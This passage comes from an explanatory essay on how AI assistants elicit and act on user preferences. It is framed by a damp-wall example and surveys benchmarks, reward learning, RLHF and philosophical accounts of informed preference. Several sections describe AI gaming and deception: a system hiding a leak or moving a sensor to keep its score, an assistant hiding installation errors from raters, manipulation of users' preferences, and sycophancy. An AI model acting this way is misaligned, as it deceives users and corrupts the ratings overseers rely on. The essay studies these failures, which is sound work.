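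The median number of explanations was zero for all five models, even though their instructions summarised the theory. The lack of explanations accounts for only part of the problem, because only about nine of the 37 features of a typical garment, and about nine of the 88 features of a film, needed one. Most of the rest needed examples. The models showed examples, but tended to describe them by the features the user had already asked for. GPT-5.2 also used a fifth of its questions to confirm things the user had already made clear.

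Saracay and colleagues then replaced the models' descriptions of items with ones that covered every feature in the catalogue. With GPT-4.1-mini, users formed preferences on 61 per cent of the features instead of 44 per cent, and the success rate rose from 36 to 46 per cent. The gain would probably be smaller with people, because a simulated user can form a preference on every feature in a description after reading it once, whereas a person would skim dozens of facts about a sweater.

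The benchmark also sorts features crudely, inferring each feature's type from the customer's past purchases. Features that the customer consistently favours count as search features, and those that are rare in the catalogue or that the customer tends to avoid count as credence features. As a result, the author's name is a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, which implausibly suggests that people need a technical explanation before they can care who wrote a book.

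More importantly, the target item fixes all the user's preferences in advance. Once an assistant explains two fabrics, the user always wants the one the target is made of. It never forgets or changes this preference, and can't be talked into the other fabric. CoShop therefore tests how well an assistant helps users discover preferences that the researchers have already chosen, but it can't show what happens when the conversation helps shape what the user wants.

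### From a vague wish to a specific one

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead arranges preferences in a hierarchy. A simulated user who wants a poem about an animal may discover that she wants it to be about a pet, and only then that she wants it to be about a cat. The assistant can help by asking about the right detail or by producing a draft that happens to contain it. Near misses also help, because a poem about a dog may show her what she doesn't want.

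In their main example, someone asks for a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what that means. One draft is too emotional and the next too distant. Only after reading both does the person realise that the essay should reveal something personal, but with emotional restraint. They couldn't have answered a question about tone before seeing the drafts.

Kim and colleagues trained two small language models by rewarding them for each preference the simulated user discovered and penalising long replies. On creative writing, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 45.2 per cent for discovery, compared with 39.0 per cent for the untrained model with instructions to help users explore. Similar instructions made the other model, Llama-3.1-8B, worse, because it mostly asked questions that the user couldn't yet answer.

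They also tested the training approach on people, using Qwen rather than Llama. Seventy-five participants each wrote a story, poem or personal essay with one of three versions of the model: the trained one, the ordinary one, or one given instructions. The share who rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10 was 84 per cent for the trained version, 80 per cent for the ordinary version and 72 per cent for the one with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, those shares represent 21, 20 and 18 people out of 25, and chance could easily produce such differences. Some participants said the trained model had anticipated what they were thinking, while others found its options overwhelming.

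The conversations somewhat support the assumption that people don't change their minds. Only four of the 75 contained a real reversal, such as a switch from fantasy to something "grounded in reality". But the sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and nobody had to live with the result. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they model discovery, in which an assistant can only bring out what the user is already disposed to like. An assistant would have much more influence over someone with no initial direction.

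People change their minds over longer periods, and an assistant that remembers their old preferences may keep acting on them. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests this with simulated conversations in which a user's preferences change. Given the full history, GPT-6 Astra identified the current preference 28.5 per cent of the time and chose the earlier one 29.5 per cent of the time. Gemini 4 Argon did better, at 63.5 and 19.5 per cent. Neither model improved when given a much shorter input that only implied the change, so the length of the history was probably not the main difficulty.

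### When satisfying people means changing them

An assistant that helps someone form a preference can also push them towards one that is easier to satisfy. It could please the woman by getting the wall dry, or by persuading her that old flats are always a little damp and that buyers find the damp charming.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this problem formally with a family of reward functions, R_θ, instead of a single fixed one. Here θ is the person's state of mind, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can change it. The same event may then score well by one state of mind and badly by another, so somebody has to decide which state of mind counts.

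In one of their examples, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. By his present standards this scores −100, but it also turns him into a believer, who scores each further round at +100. If the system adds up Bob's own judgement at each moment, *n* rounds are worth

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

Leaving him alone is worth 0, so converting him pays from the third round onwards. Other ways of deciding whose judgement counts have problems too:

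| Whose judgement counts | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converts him, if it has at least three rounds |
| Bob's at the end | Converts him, even if it has only one round |
| Bob's at the start | Leaves him alone, but would keep him a believer if he began as one |
| Every Bob he could become, with a veto for each | Does nothing |

Even an assistant that follows a person's original wishes can leave him with a life he hates. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an assistant encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds he dislikes the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because it still serves his original ambition. Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably prevent manipulation, because it rules out slow manipulation but not clickbait, which works immediately.

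Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be much use. They also argue that the mathematics alone may not be enough to determine which influence is legitimate. Bob's numbers could equally fit a boy who hates reading until a patient tutor teaches him to love it, and most people would approve of the tutor.

Because θ includes beliefs, their definition of influence covers telling the woman about the leak as well as talking her into liking damp. The rule that gives every possible self a veto could even forbid the warning, because while she is sure that the damp is condensation, she may regard a plumber's visit as a waste of money.

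### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, accept that any assistant people use regularly will influence what they want, and propose limits on how it may do so. Their workshop paper sets five conditions:

1. The assistant should not increase conflict between a person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values.
2. The person should endorse what happened when she looks back on it.
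3. Her preferences should not change too much or too fast because of the assistant.
4. Her factual beliefs should not become less accurate.
5. When the assistant is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The third condition compares her with how she would have developed under some baseline, such as no assistant or, in education, a human tutor. If Δₜ is the distance between her expected preferences at time *t* with the assistant and under the baseline, then

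Δₜ ≤ δ at every step, and Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

where δ limits the size of the change at any one time and B limits the total. Kanwal and Tran leave the baseline, the measure of distance and both limits open, and they report no experiment of their own.

The conditions work best together. The second would not protect Bob, because he would be delighted with his conversion afterwards, but the fourth would if somebody could establish that the theories were false. The conditions can also conflict. News of the leak makes the woman's beliefs more accurate, as the fourth condition encourages, but it may change her mind about plumbers within a minute. If wanting a plumber counts as a preference, that could break the limit on sudden change. One solution would be to apply the limit only to final goals, since the news changes how she tries to get a dry wall, not whether she wants one.

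### Can anyone tell informing from steering?

That solution suggests a simple test, in which an assistant informs people when it changes their beliefs and steers them when it changes their goals. Kanwal and Tran cite their own earlier research, in which correcting students' mistaken theories about education changed what they wanted from it, which fits the informing half of the test. But the test doesn't help when a person has clear goals and has never decided how to trade one against another, such as noise against speed.

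In an experiment that Slovic describes, people considered two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67 per cent picked that programme. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. If someone filled in $40 million as the cost of the programme that saved more lives, for example, and it actually cost $55 million, she would presumably choose the other one. By this reasoning, only 4 per cent would have picked the programme that saved more lives.

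Choosing between options makes people look for a good reason, and saving lives is an excellent one. Filling in a number makes them weigh lives against money. An assistant could therefore steer people to a particular answer just by deciding which question to ask, without giving them a new goal. Kanwal and Tran's condition about accurate beliefs would not prevent this, because neither method involved a lie.

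People's own reports are unlikely to settle whether they have been steered, because someone who has been may sincerely deny it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, point out that people have preferences about how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to acquire a taste for wine by learning about it, but not through subliminal messages. The paper cites an argument that subliminal influence is wrong because it leaves people unable to understand why they want something. But Nisbett and Wilson's stocking shoppers couldn't explain their choice either, and nobody had meant the position of the stockings to sway them, so being unable to explain a preference doesn't show that someone else shaped it deliberately.

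Larger experiments on social media show that systems can influence people without arguing with them, but they provide less evidence about preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite one in which Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 users and found a shift in the emotions they expressed. Even a tiny shift would be detectable with so many people, and expressing an emotion in a post is different from having a preference. In another experiment, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 US elections became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. None of these experiments tested an assistant that adapts its wording to one person over a long conversation.

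A more practical check is whether people reach the same preference when the same facts are presented differently. Researchers could repeat the sweater study with different examples, or with explanations by two writers who favoured different fabrics. If people tended to prefer the fabric their writer favoured, the explanations would be steering them. An assistant could try a small version of this with one user by asking about the same preference in two ways.

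The assistant might first offer the woman a choice between a loud machine that dries the wall in three weeks and a quiet one that takes six. She would probably choose the fast one, because the sale is a good reason to want the wall dry sooner. The assistant could then ask how many extra weeks she would accept for a machine she could sleep next to. If she says four, her answers conflict, since the quiet machine takes only three weeks longer. The assistant should show her both answers and let her decide, ideally after she has heard the machines.

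The order of the questions may still influence the preference she ends up with. Doctors face the same difficulty when they help patients choose a treatment. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's view that a doctor who informs a patient is also helping to construct the patient's preferences, and should do so consciously but without dominating. MacLean offers no simple rules for this. An assistant can at least avoid choosing the form of a question to steer the answer, though this is harder if the shop that sells the dehumidifiers also runs the assistant.

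## What goes wrong when a system optimises on a preference it has misread?

However carefully an assistant asks, it will get some of what the woman wants slightly wrong. A slight error does little harm if the assistant is only choosing between two dehumidifiers, but it can do great harm when a system searches through many plans for the one with the highest score. A plan can score highly because it gives her what she wants or because the error inflates its score, and the search does not distinguish between the two.

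*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of Stanford lecture notes, begins with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold without foreseeing that he would lose his food and his daughter. The notes then discuss a less obvious mistake, rewarding an instrumental goal as if it were final.

### Rewarding a means as an end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates the problem with Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Her assistant should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if she dislikes vegetables and eats them for her health.

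Marklund and colleagues describe a world with three states to show how much damage this confusion can do. In the common state the reward is 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. A successful attempt leads to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1 and the system can either stay or move on. Moving on leads to the final goal, which has a large reward M, and then back to the common state.

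Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. A system that always moves on takes 102 steps on average to go round once and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. If someone mistakenly sets the reward for the instrumental goal at 5 instead of −1, going round appears to earn 105 in 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal appears to earn 5 per step. The system therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result.

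While the system keeps going round, the error affects only one step in 102 and raises the average by 0.06, so a check against normal behaviour would hardly reveal it. Optimisation then leads the system to behaviour in which the error affects every step. In this example, any reward above 0.99 for the instrumental goal is enough to cause this, which is an error of about two points on a scale that runs to 100.

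Two features make the example so sensitive. The system can't reach the final goal often, and it can stay as long as it likes at an unrewarding step on the way. Marklund and colleagues define the mistake as mixing a state's reward *r* with its value *V*, meaning the future reward it leads to:

mistaken reward = (1 − b)r + bV

where *b* is the degree of confusion. However small *b* is, the worst result follows if M is large enough and ε small enough. They prove this only for the three-state example, and they think their definition is probably too strict for real settings.

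Learning rewards from people's choices can produce this mistake. A common method shows people two short clips of behaviour and assumes they judge only what happens in each clip, but people also care about the situation each clip ends in. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, and people judge it by what it leads to, the method learns the value of each state and treats it as the reward. In 2024, Marklund and Van Roy proposed an alternative that counts both the rewards within a clip and the value of its last state, and estimates the two separately.

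In an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, a system learned a reward for the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from human feedback. The player has to use a ladder to reach a key. The trained system climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

### A system told to keep the reading low

Suppose the woman connects a humidity sensor to a home automation system and tells it to keep the reading low. The system gets a point for every hour below 50 per cent. She wants a low reading so that the wall will dry, and a dry wall so that she can sell the flat. The system can keep collecting points every hour, although she can sell the flat only once.

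The easiest way to collect points is to run the dehumidifier constantly beside the sensor. Mending the pipe would lose points, because a plumber would have to open the wall and moisture from the wet plaster would raise the reading for weeks. The repair wouldn't gain points later either, because the dehumidifier already keeps the reading low. A system that discovered the leak would therefore have no reason to report it.

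Adding a reward for the sale might not help. If the sale earned 1,000 points and ended the system's job, each month of delay would still earn about 720 points for low readings. An ordinary humidistat can't do much damage with this error, because it can only switch a machine on and off. A system that can also move the sensor or reschedule viewings has more ways to exploit the error.

### Ratings from people with different needs

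Developers rarely write a language model's reward function by hand. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a *reward model* to predict their choices. The reward model gives each response a score, using the same kind of formula that Morris and colleagues fitted to choices between homes. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the predicted odds that people prefer the first response to the second.

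The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, usually while limiting how far it can depart from its earlier behaviour. The scores estimate what people want, and training can exploit errors in those estimates just as the automation system exploits the humidity reading.

One source of error is *hidden context*. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines this as anything that affects a rating but that the reward model doesn't receive, such as who the rater is or what they believe. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college.

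Suppose 80 per cent of students have high incomes and lose 1 point by reading about the grants, while the other 20 per cent gain 20 points. The average gain from including the grants is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20 = 3.2 points. But 80 per cent of ratings favour leaving them out, so the reward model scores the answer with the grants lower by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Training then teaches the model to leave out the grants, because the ratings record which answer each student prefers but not how strongly.

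Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when there are more than two responses, the reward model ranks them by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of votes against the others. Suppose raters compare three answers to a question about damp. Sixty per cent have condensation and rank a plain list of dehumidifiers first, then a list with one line about leaks, then an essay on leaks. Forty per cent have leaks and rank the list with the line first, then the essay, then the plain list.

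| Answer | Against the plain list | Against the list with a line | Against the essay | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| List with a line | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Essay | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The list with a line wins under Borda count, although 60 per cent of raters prefer the plain list to either alternative. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that Borda count can fail to select an option that beats every other head to head. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) says the rule favours "breadth of acceptability", which helps the woman here. But if the comparisons had left out the essay, which no rater likes best, the plain list would have won by 60 to 40 and she would not have heard about leaks.

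Raters can also gain by lying. If the people with condensation pretended to like the line about leaks least of all, its count would fall to 40 per cent and the plain list would win. More data would not fix the underlying problem, since Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which response is best on average.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much the average user could lose from this. Their result depends on β, a number representing how reliably people choose the response that is better for them. With β at 5 and one comparison from each user, no method can guarantee the average user more than about 40 per cent of the best achievable benefit. When β is large, the standard method's worst case is at least about twice as bad as the best method's. These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much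 smaller. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) cites a later paper, which Haghtalab co-wrote, whose title describes the standard method as "a decent utilitarian aligner".

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a range of possible scores for each response and choosing responses by the low end of that range. They tested this on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, using ratings that mixed the aims of helpfulness and harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25 per cent of the time, and the best cautious version did so 13 per cent of the time. On ordinary prompts, the cautious version picked the more helpful answer 66 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the standard model.

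### Ratings from people who saw only part of what happened

Raters may also be mistaken about what the system did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse raters who see only part of what happened and fill in the rest from their beliefs. The reward model then learns how good the result looks to them:

learned score = sum over possible events of P(event | what the rater saw) × value of the event

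Suppose a dry wall is worth 10 and a wet one 0. A rater sees the humidity reading fall and thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the wall is drying, so the learned score is 9. But the pipe is still leaking, so the true value is 0. If the system has the wall opened instead, the rater sees a hole and a rising reading, and thinks the repair has a 30 per cent chance of working. The learned score is 3, although the repair will work and is worth 10. Collecting more ratings of this kind would only make the developers more confident in the wrong scores.

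In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages when an installation fails. If raters are not suspicious enough of a missing message, training teaches the assistant to hide errors, which the paper calls *deceptive inflation*. Training can also lead to *overjustification*, where an assistant gives up something of value to avoid being underrated, for instance by printing a long log that the user would rather not see. Lang and colleagues prove that training leads to at least one of these problems when the best behaviour is not the one that looks best to raters, assuming that the same events always look the same to the rater.

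If developers knew what raters believed, they could allow for those beliefs when interpreting the ratings. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where the standard method had failed. Accounting for raters' beliefs led to the best behaviour in three, although they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the ratings left the goal ambiguous because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. The ratings therefore could not show how much the user minded errors being hidden.

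Later papers try to make this remedy practical. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes treating each rating as a judgement of what the rater believes the system did. It cites an experiment in which a robot hand earned good ratings by placing itself in front of a ball, because on video it seemed to be holding the ball. *RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate, and reports that models trained this way served users' underlying interests better. The woman's rating would be more informative after she had seen the wall in spring, but a simulation based on the mistaken assumption that the damp was condensation would show her a dry wall.

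### Does training on ratings teach models to agree?

If raters share a user's false belief, or dislike seeing anyone contradicted, their ratings may reward agreement. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the change to too much focus on short-term feedback. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal.

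Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how training can turn a small bias in the ratings into a large change in behaviour. In the simplest case, every agreeing answer scores *g* points more than every correcting one. Training with strength β then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(βg)

If a model agrees with a false belief 20 per cent of the time and *g* is 1, training at a strength of 1 raises this to 40 per cent, and training at a strength of 3 raises it to 83 per cent. If *g* is negative, the same training makes the model agree less.

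Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models favour agreeing with users or correcting them. They took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each. The reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increased agreement on those questions and reduced it on the rest.

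However, ratings may not be the main cause. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared how often raters preferred the more agreeable of two responses with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was only 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points across three large collections of ratings, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. The difference also depended on who was rating. When the user made an invalid moral claim, visitors to a public website for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while raters in a collection designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one, by 2.3 points.

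Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed three families of open models through training. Before preference training, models learn to imitate example answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. By the end of that stage, the models in the study already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models were small, and many of their example answers came from other models that had already learned from preferences. Preferences may therefore still have had an indirect effect.

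*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why studies disagree about the cause. Models trained only to predict text gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answer when a user simply objected to it. Every model with further training gave way more often, even after supervised fine-tuning alone. An assistant may therefore accept the woman's word about condensation because of what it learned from predicting text, while later training may be the main reason it drops a correct warning when she objects.

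Learning more about a user can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. Storing elicited preferences may make an assistant less likely to correct the beliefs behind them.

### Keeping the objective uncertain

Any single reward function may be wrong, so one proposed remedy is for the system to consider several. Van Roy points out that the genie could have spared Midas by asking, "are you really sure? even food?"

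*Inverse reward design*, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats a stated goal as evidence about the true one. The system assumes that the person chose a goal that would work in the situations she had in mind:

P(true goal | stated goal) ∝ P(true goal) × P(she would state this goal | true goal, situations she had in mind)

The woman was picturing a sensor on a damp wall. In that situation, someone who wanted a low reading and someone who wanted a dry wall would give the same instruction, so the instruction can't tell them apart. The two goals come apart only when the system considers something she didn't picture, such as moving the sensor. If both are equally likely, the plans might score as follows:

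| Plan | She wants a low reading | She wants a dry wall | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the sensor to a dry cupboard | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Find the leak and mend it | 7 | 10 | 8.5 |

A system that took her words literally would move the sensor, but one that remained uncertain about what she wanted would fix the leak, and would do so even more readily if it gave extra weight to the worst case.

An *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, adds the person as a second player. She and the system are trying to maximise the same reward function, but only she knows what it is, so the system has a reason to watch her, ask questions and accept her veto. If U is the value to her of a plan, and doing nothing is worth 0, then a veto that she uses correctly gives

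E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the average result if she blocks every harmful plan, and the right side is the best the system can do alone. Suppose the plan is to buy a dehumidifier and then redecorate. There is a 70 per cent chance that the damp is condensation, which makes the plan worth 10, and a 30 per cent chance that it is a leak, which makes it worth −10. The average result is 4 if the system acts alone, and 7 if she knows the cause and blocks the plan when it is a leak.

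The woman's veto would not be well informed. She is sure it is condensation, so she would approve the plan in either case, and the average would still be 4. Deferring to her protects her if the system is wrong about what she wants, but not if they are both wrong about the wall.

The remedy also fails if her true preference isn't among the system's hypotheses. She wants a dry wall but dreads involving her neighbour, and neither of the system's two hypotheses includes that dread. Under both, mending the leak is worth more than doing nothing, so the system offers to book a plumber, and she refuses.

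The system now has to explain her refusal using the hypotheses it has. Suppose it thinks that someone who wanted a low reading would refuse 20 per cent of the time, because repairs would raise the reading, and someone who wanted a dry wall only 2 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule,

P(low reading | refusal) = (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

Moving the sensor now scores 9.1 on average and mending the leak 7.3, so the system moves the sensor. If it treats a second refusal as fresh evidence, it assigns a 99 per cent probability to a goal she doesn't have. It then calculates that asking her would gain almost nothing, although its estimate is further from the truth than when it started.

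Her refusal was a warning sign, because the system had assigned it a probability of only 11 per cent, averaged over its two hypotheses. One surprise may be chance, but several suggest that the list of hypotheses is missing something. The system could then stop updating, leave the sensor where it is, and ask what she would dislike about a repair. She may not be able to say, but the system would at least avoid acting on false certainty.

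### What to check and what to keep reversible

This suggests that the system should start with facts that would change the plan and that the woman can't settle by stating a preference. It could check whether the patch stays wet in warm, dry weather, and whether the plaster is still damp after the dehumidifier has been off for a week. Both checks are easy, and the second measures the wall, whereas the system is scored on an air reading. A poorly chosen check can mislead, though. Her water meter, for example, would show no leak, because the pipe belongs to her neighbour.

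While the cause is uncertain, the system should prefer steps it can undo. It can hire a dehumidifier instead of buying one, and keep the sensor in place so that later readings remain comparable with earlier ones. It should also wait to book the decorator. Suppose wasted decorating would mean a loss of 4, and a week's delay a loss of 0.5. If there is a 30 per cent chance of a leak, booking now risks an average loss of 1.2, so it is better to wait a week for a check that would settle the cause. If other evidence brings the chance of a leak below 12.5 per cent, it is better to book without waiting for the check.

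Waiting can be risky, because a leak keeps damaging the wall and spring is getting closer. The system also needs to know what she cares about to judge whether a step is reversible. A message to the neighbour is easy to send and looks harmless to a system that has never considered the quarrel. She could not take the message back, so the system should ask her before it contacts anyone on her behalf.

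## Should an assistant follow the request or the preference it infers?

Suppose the woman mentions that the patch stays wet even in warm, dry weather. She asked for a dehumidifier, but the assistant now thinks a leak is more likely than condensation, and guesses that she would rather have the pipe mended. It can do what she asked, or what it believes she would ask for if she knew about the leak.

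### Six standards

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes six things that an AI system could align with. Each would lead the assistant to help her differently:

| Standard | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Find the cheapest good dehumidifier, even if it is far too big for a flat |
| Expressed intentions | Find a cheap one that suits a flat with a damp wall |
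| Revealed preferences | Find a dehumidifier and leave plumbers out of it, because she has always avoided calling them |
| Informed preferences | Help her get the leak mended, if possible without a quarrel |
| Interests | Get the leak mended for the sake of her health and finances, and perhaps encourage her to make peace with the neighbour |
| Values | Also consider the neighbour, whose pipe is leaking, and the buyer, who ought to hear about the damp |

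Hardly anyone wants an assistant to follow instructions completely literally. Following the user's intentions is better, but she does intend to buy a dehumidifier, because of a false belief. Her past behaviour may reflect the same belief.

Gabriel raises two more problems with revealed preferences. Behaviour provides little evidence about what people would want in rare situations such as emergencies, like water coming through the ceiling. People also adapt to hardship. Someone who has lived in damp flats all her life may ask only for a machine that makes the damp bearable, because she no longer expects dry walls.

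Informed preferences correct for false beliefs, but they can still be harmful. Once she knows about the leak, the woman might decide to run a dehumidifier until the viewings are over and sell before the stain comes back. As Gabriel points out, following Hume, a person can be fully informed and reason well about how to get what she wants, and still want something that harms herself or others.

An assistant that acted in her interests could also choose this plan, since deceiving the buyer might make her richer. It could also override things she cares about. For example, most accounts of well-being include good relationships, so the assistant might press her to befriend a man she can't stand.

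Gabriel favours principles that combine several of these standards, such as letting people direct the assistant unless this would harm somebody else. That principle would stop the assistant from helping to hide the damp from a buyer. It doesn't settle whether the assistant should follow her request or her informed preference when only she is affected.

### What she would want if she knew

Philosophers and economists developed the idea of informed preferences to explain what is good for a person. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The woman's desire for a dehumidifier would probably disappear once she had seen the pipe. Her dread of the neighbour might fade too if it came from one bad-tempered conversation years ago, but it might survive if he really is unpleasant.

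The economist John Harsanyi distinguished a person's manifest preferences, which her behaviour shows, from her true preferences, which she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a good state of mind for choosing. We can then say that she is making a mistake without claiming to know better than she does what matters in life.

Peter Railton refined the idea in 1986 by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

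On Railton's account, an inspection is useful to the woman because an informed version of her would tell the actual woman to have her wall inspected. A simple informed-preference theory might imply that the inspection is no use to her, since she would have no reason to pay for one if she already knew everything about the wall.

### Can full information give one answer?

A single fact may be enough in the case of the leak, but larger choices require much more knowledge. Suppose the woman is selling her flat to move to a fishing village. To be fully informed, she would need to know what it is like to live there for twenty years, and what it is like to stay where she is.

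David Sobel argued in 1994 that a person can't know, from a single point of view, what all the lives open to her would be like. Some lives are partly shaped by ignorance of the alternatives, and somebody who has experienced many other lives can't know what that ignorance is like. If she sampled the lives one after another, each would affect how she experienced the next. She might instead forget each life before trying another and recover all the memories at the end, but it is unclear why her reaction to so many memories at once should be authoritative. Different ways of informing her might therefore produce different preferences.

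Full information might also change her too much. Sobel suggested that an idealised self could view her ordinary life with something like the horror we might feel at living with severe brain damage, and might not want it to continue. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that anyone able to absorb so much information would need a different personality and capacities, so it is doubtful that her preferences would still reveal what is good for the original person.

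Rosati also asked why a person should accept the verdict. The woman may not care that a perfectly informed version of herself would stay in the city. If something can be good for her only if she is capable of caring about it, she has little reason to accept a verdict that doesn't matter to her.

One reply is to require less information. Learning that a pipe leaks need not change her personality or require her to live another life. An assistant could also rely on an informed preference only where every reasonable way of presenting the facts leads to the same answer. This is probably true of mending the pipe, but it may not be true of moving to the village or choosing between a fast, loud machine and a slow, quiet one. In those cases the assistant should give her the facts and let her choose.

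Railton's version also partly answers the worry about changed personality, because the informed self is advising the actual woman and has to take her personality and circumstances into account. However, it doesn't guarantee that the informed self would care about her. In 1996, Rosati proposed a further condition, that the person herself, in ordinary good conditions for reflection, would care about what she would want if idealised in that way. The woman would probably care in the case of the leak, since most people want to know if they are about to waste money on a false assumption, but she might not in the case of the village.

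Even if these replies succeed, they don't show that an assistant may act on an informed preference. They concern what is good for the woman, which the assistant is only estimating. A surgeon who is sure that a patient would agree to an operation if she understood it still has to explain the operation and ask. In most cases the assistant can likewise tell the woman about the leak and ask what she wants.

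### The reasons behind a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even informed preferences are the wrong target for an assistant. People construct preferences from their values and their reasons for acting, so a preference is evidence of those values and reasons. The woman prefers a dehumidifier to a plumber because she thinks it will dry the wall and because it lets her avoid the neighbour. The leak means the dehumidifier won't dry the wall, but it would still let her avoid the neighbour.

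An assistant that stored only her ranking of the two options would have to learn a new ranking when the facts changed. An assistant that understood her reasons could infer that she might welcome a repair arranged by the building's managing agent, because it would dry the wall and spare her the conversation.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether one score can represent everything she values. She may be willing to trade a noisy month against £50, but have no rate at which she would trade a quarrel against money. In their view, learning a reward function suits only narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trades. A broader assistant should follow standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant would still pay attention to preferences, but increasing the user's preference score would not be its final goal.

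This explains why a good assistant might mention the leak without showing that the woman already prefers to hear about it. People expect this of a competent assistant, as they would of a decent shop assistant. But appealing to the role doesn't settle the hard cases, because people disagree about how far a good assistant should question a request, and somebody has to write the standard before everyone affected has agreed on it.

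Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, defines alignment more narrowly: an AI system is aligned with its operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. An assistant that buys apples because it thinks its operator likes them is aligned even if she prefers oranges, because it is only mistaken about what she likes. Such an assistant would also decide whether to ask her by weighing how much the choice matters, how confident it is, and how annoying the question would be.

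By this definition, an assistant that orders a dehumidifier because it honestly believes the damp is condensation is aligned with the woman, but one that discovers the leak and keeps quiet so that its humidity readings stay low is not. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. The honest assistant needs better information, which might only help the other one hide the leak.

However, as Christiano acknowledges, the definition leaves "what the operator wants" unclear. It could mean the dehumidifier she requested, the dry wall she hopes for or the repair she would choose if she knew. The definition also doesn't account for how serious a mistake is. An assistant that means well but misunderstands what she wants could still start the quarrel she was trying to avoid.

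### Act, tell or comply

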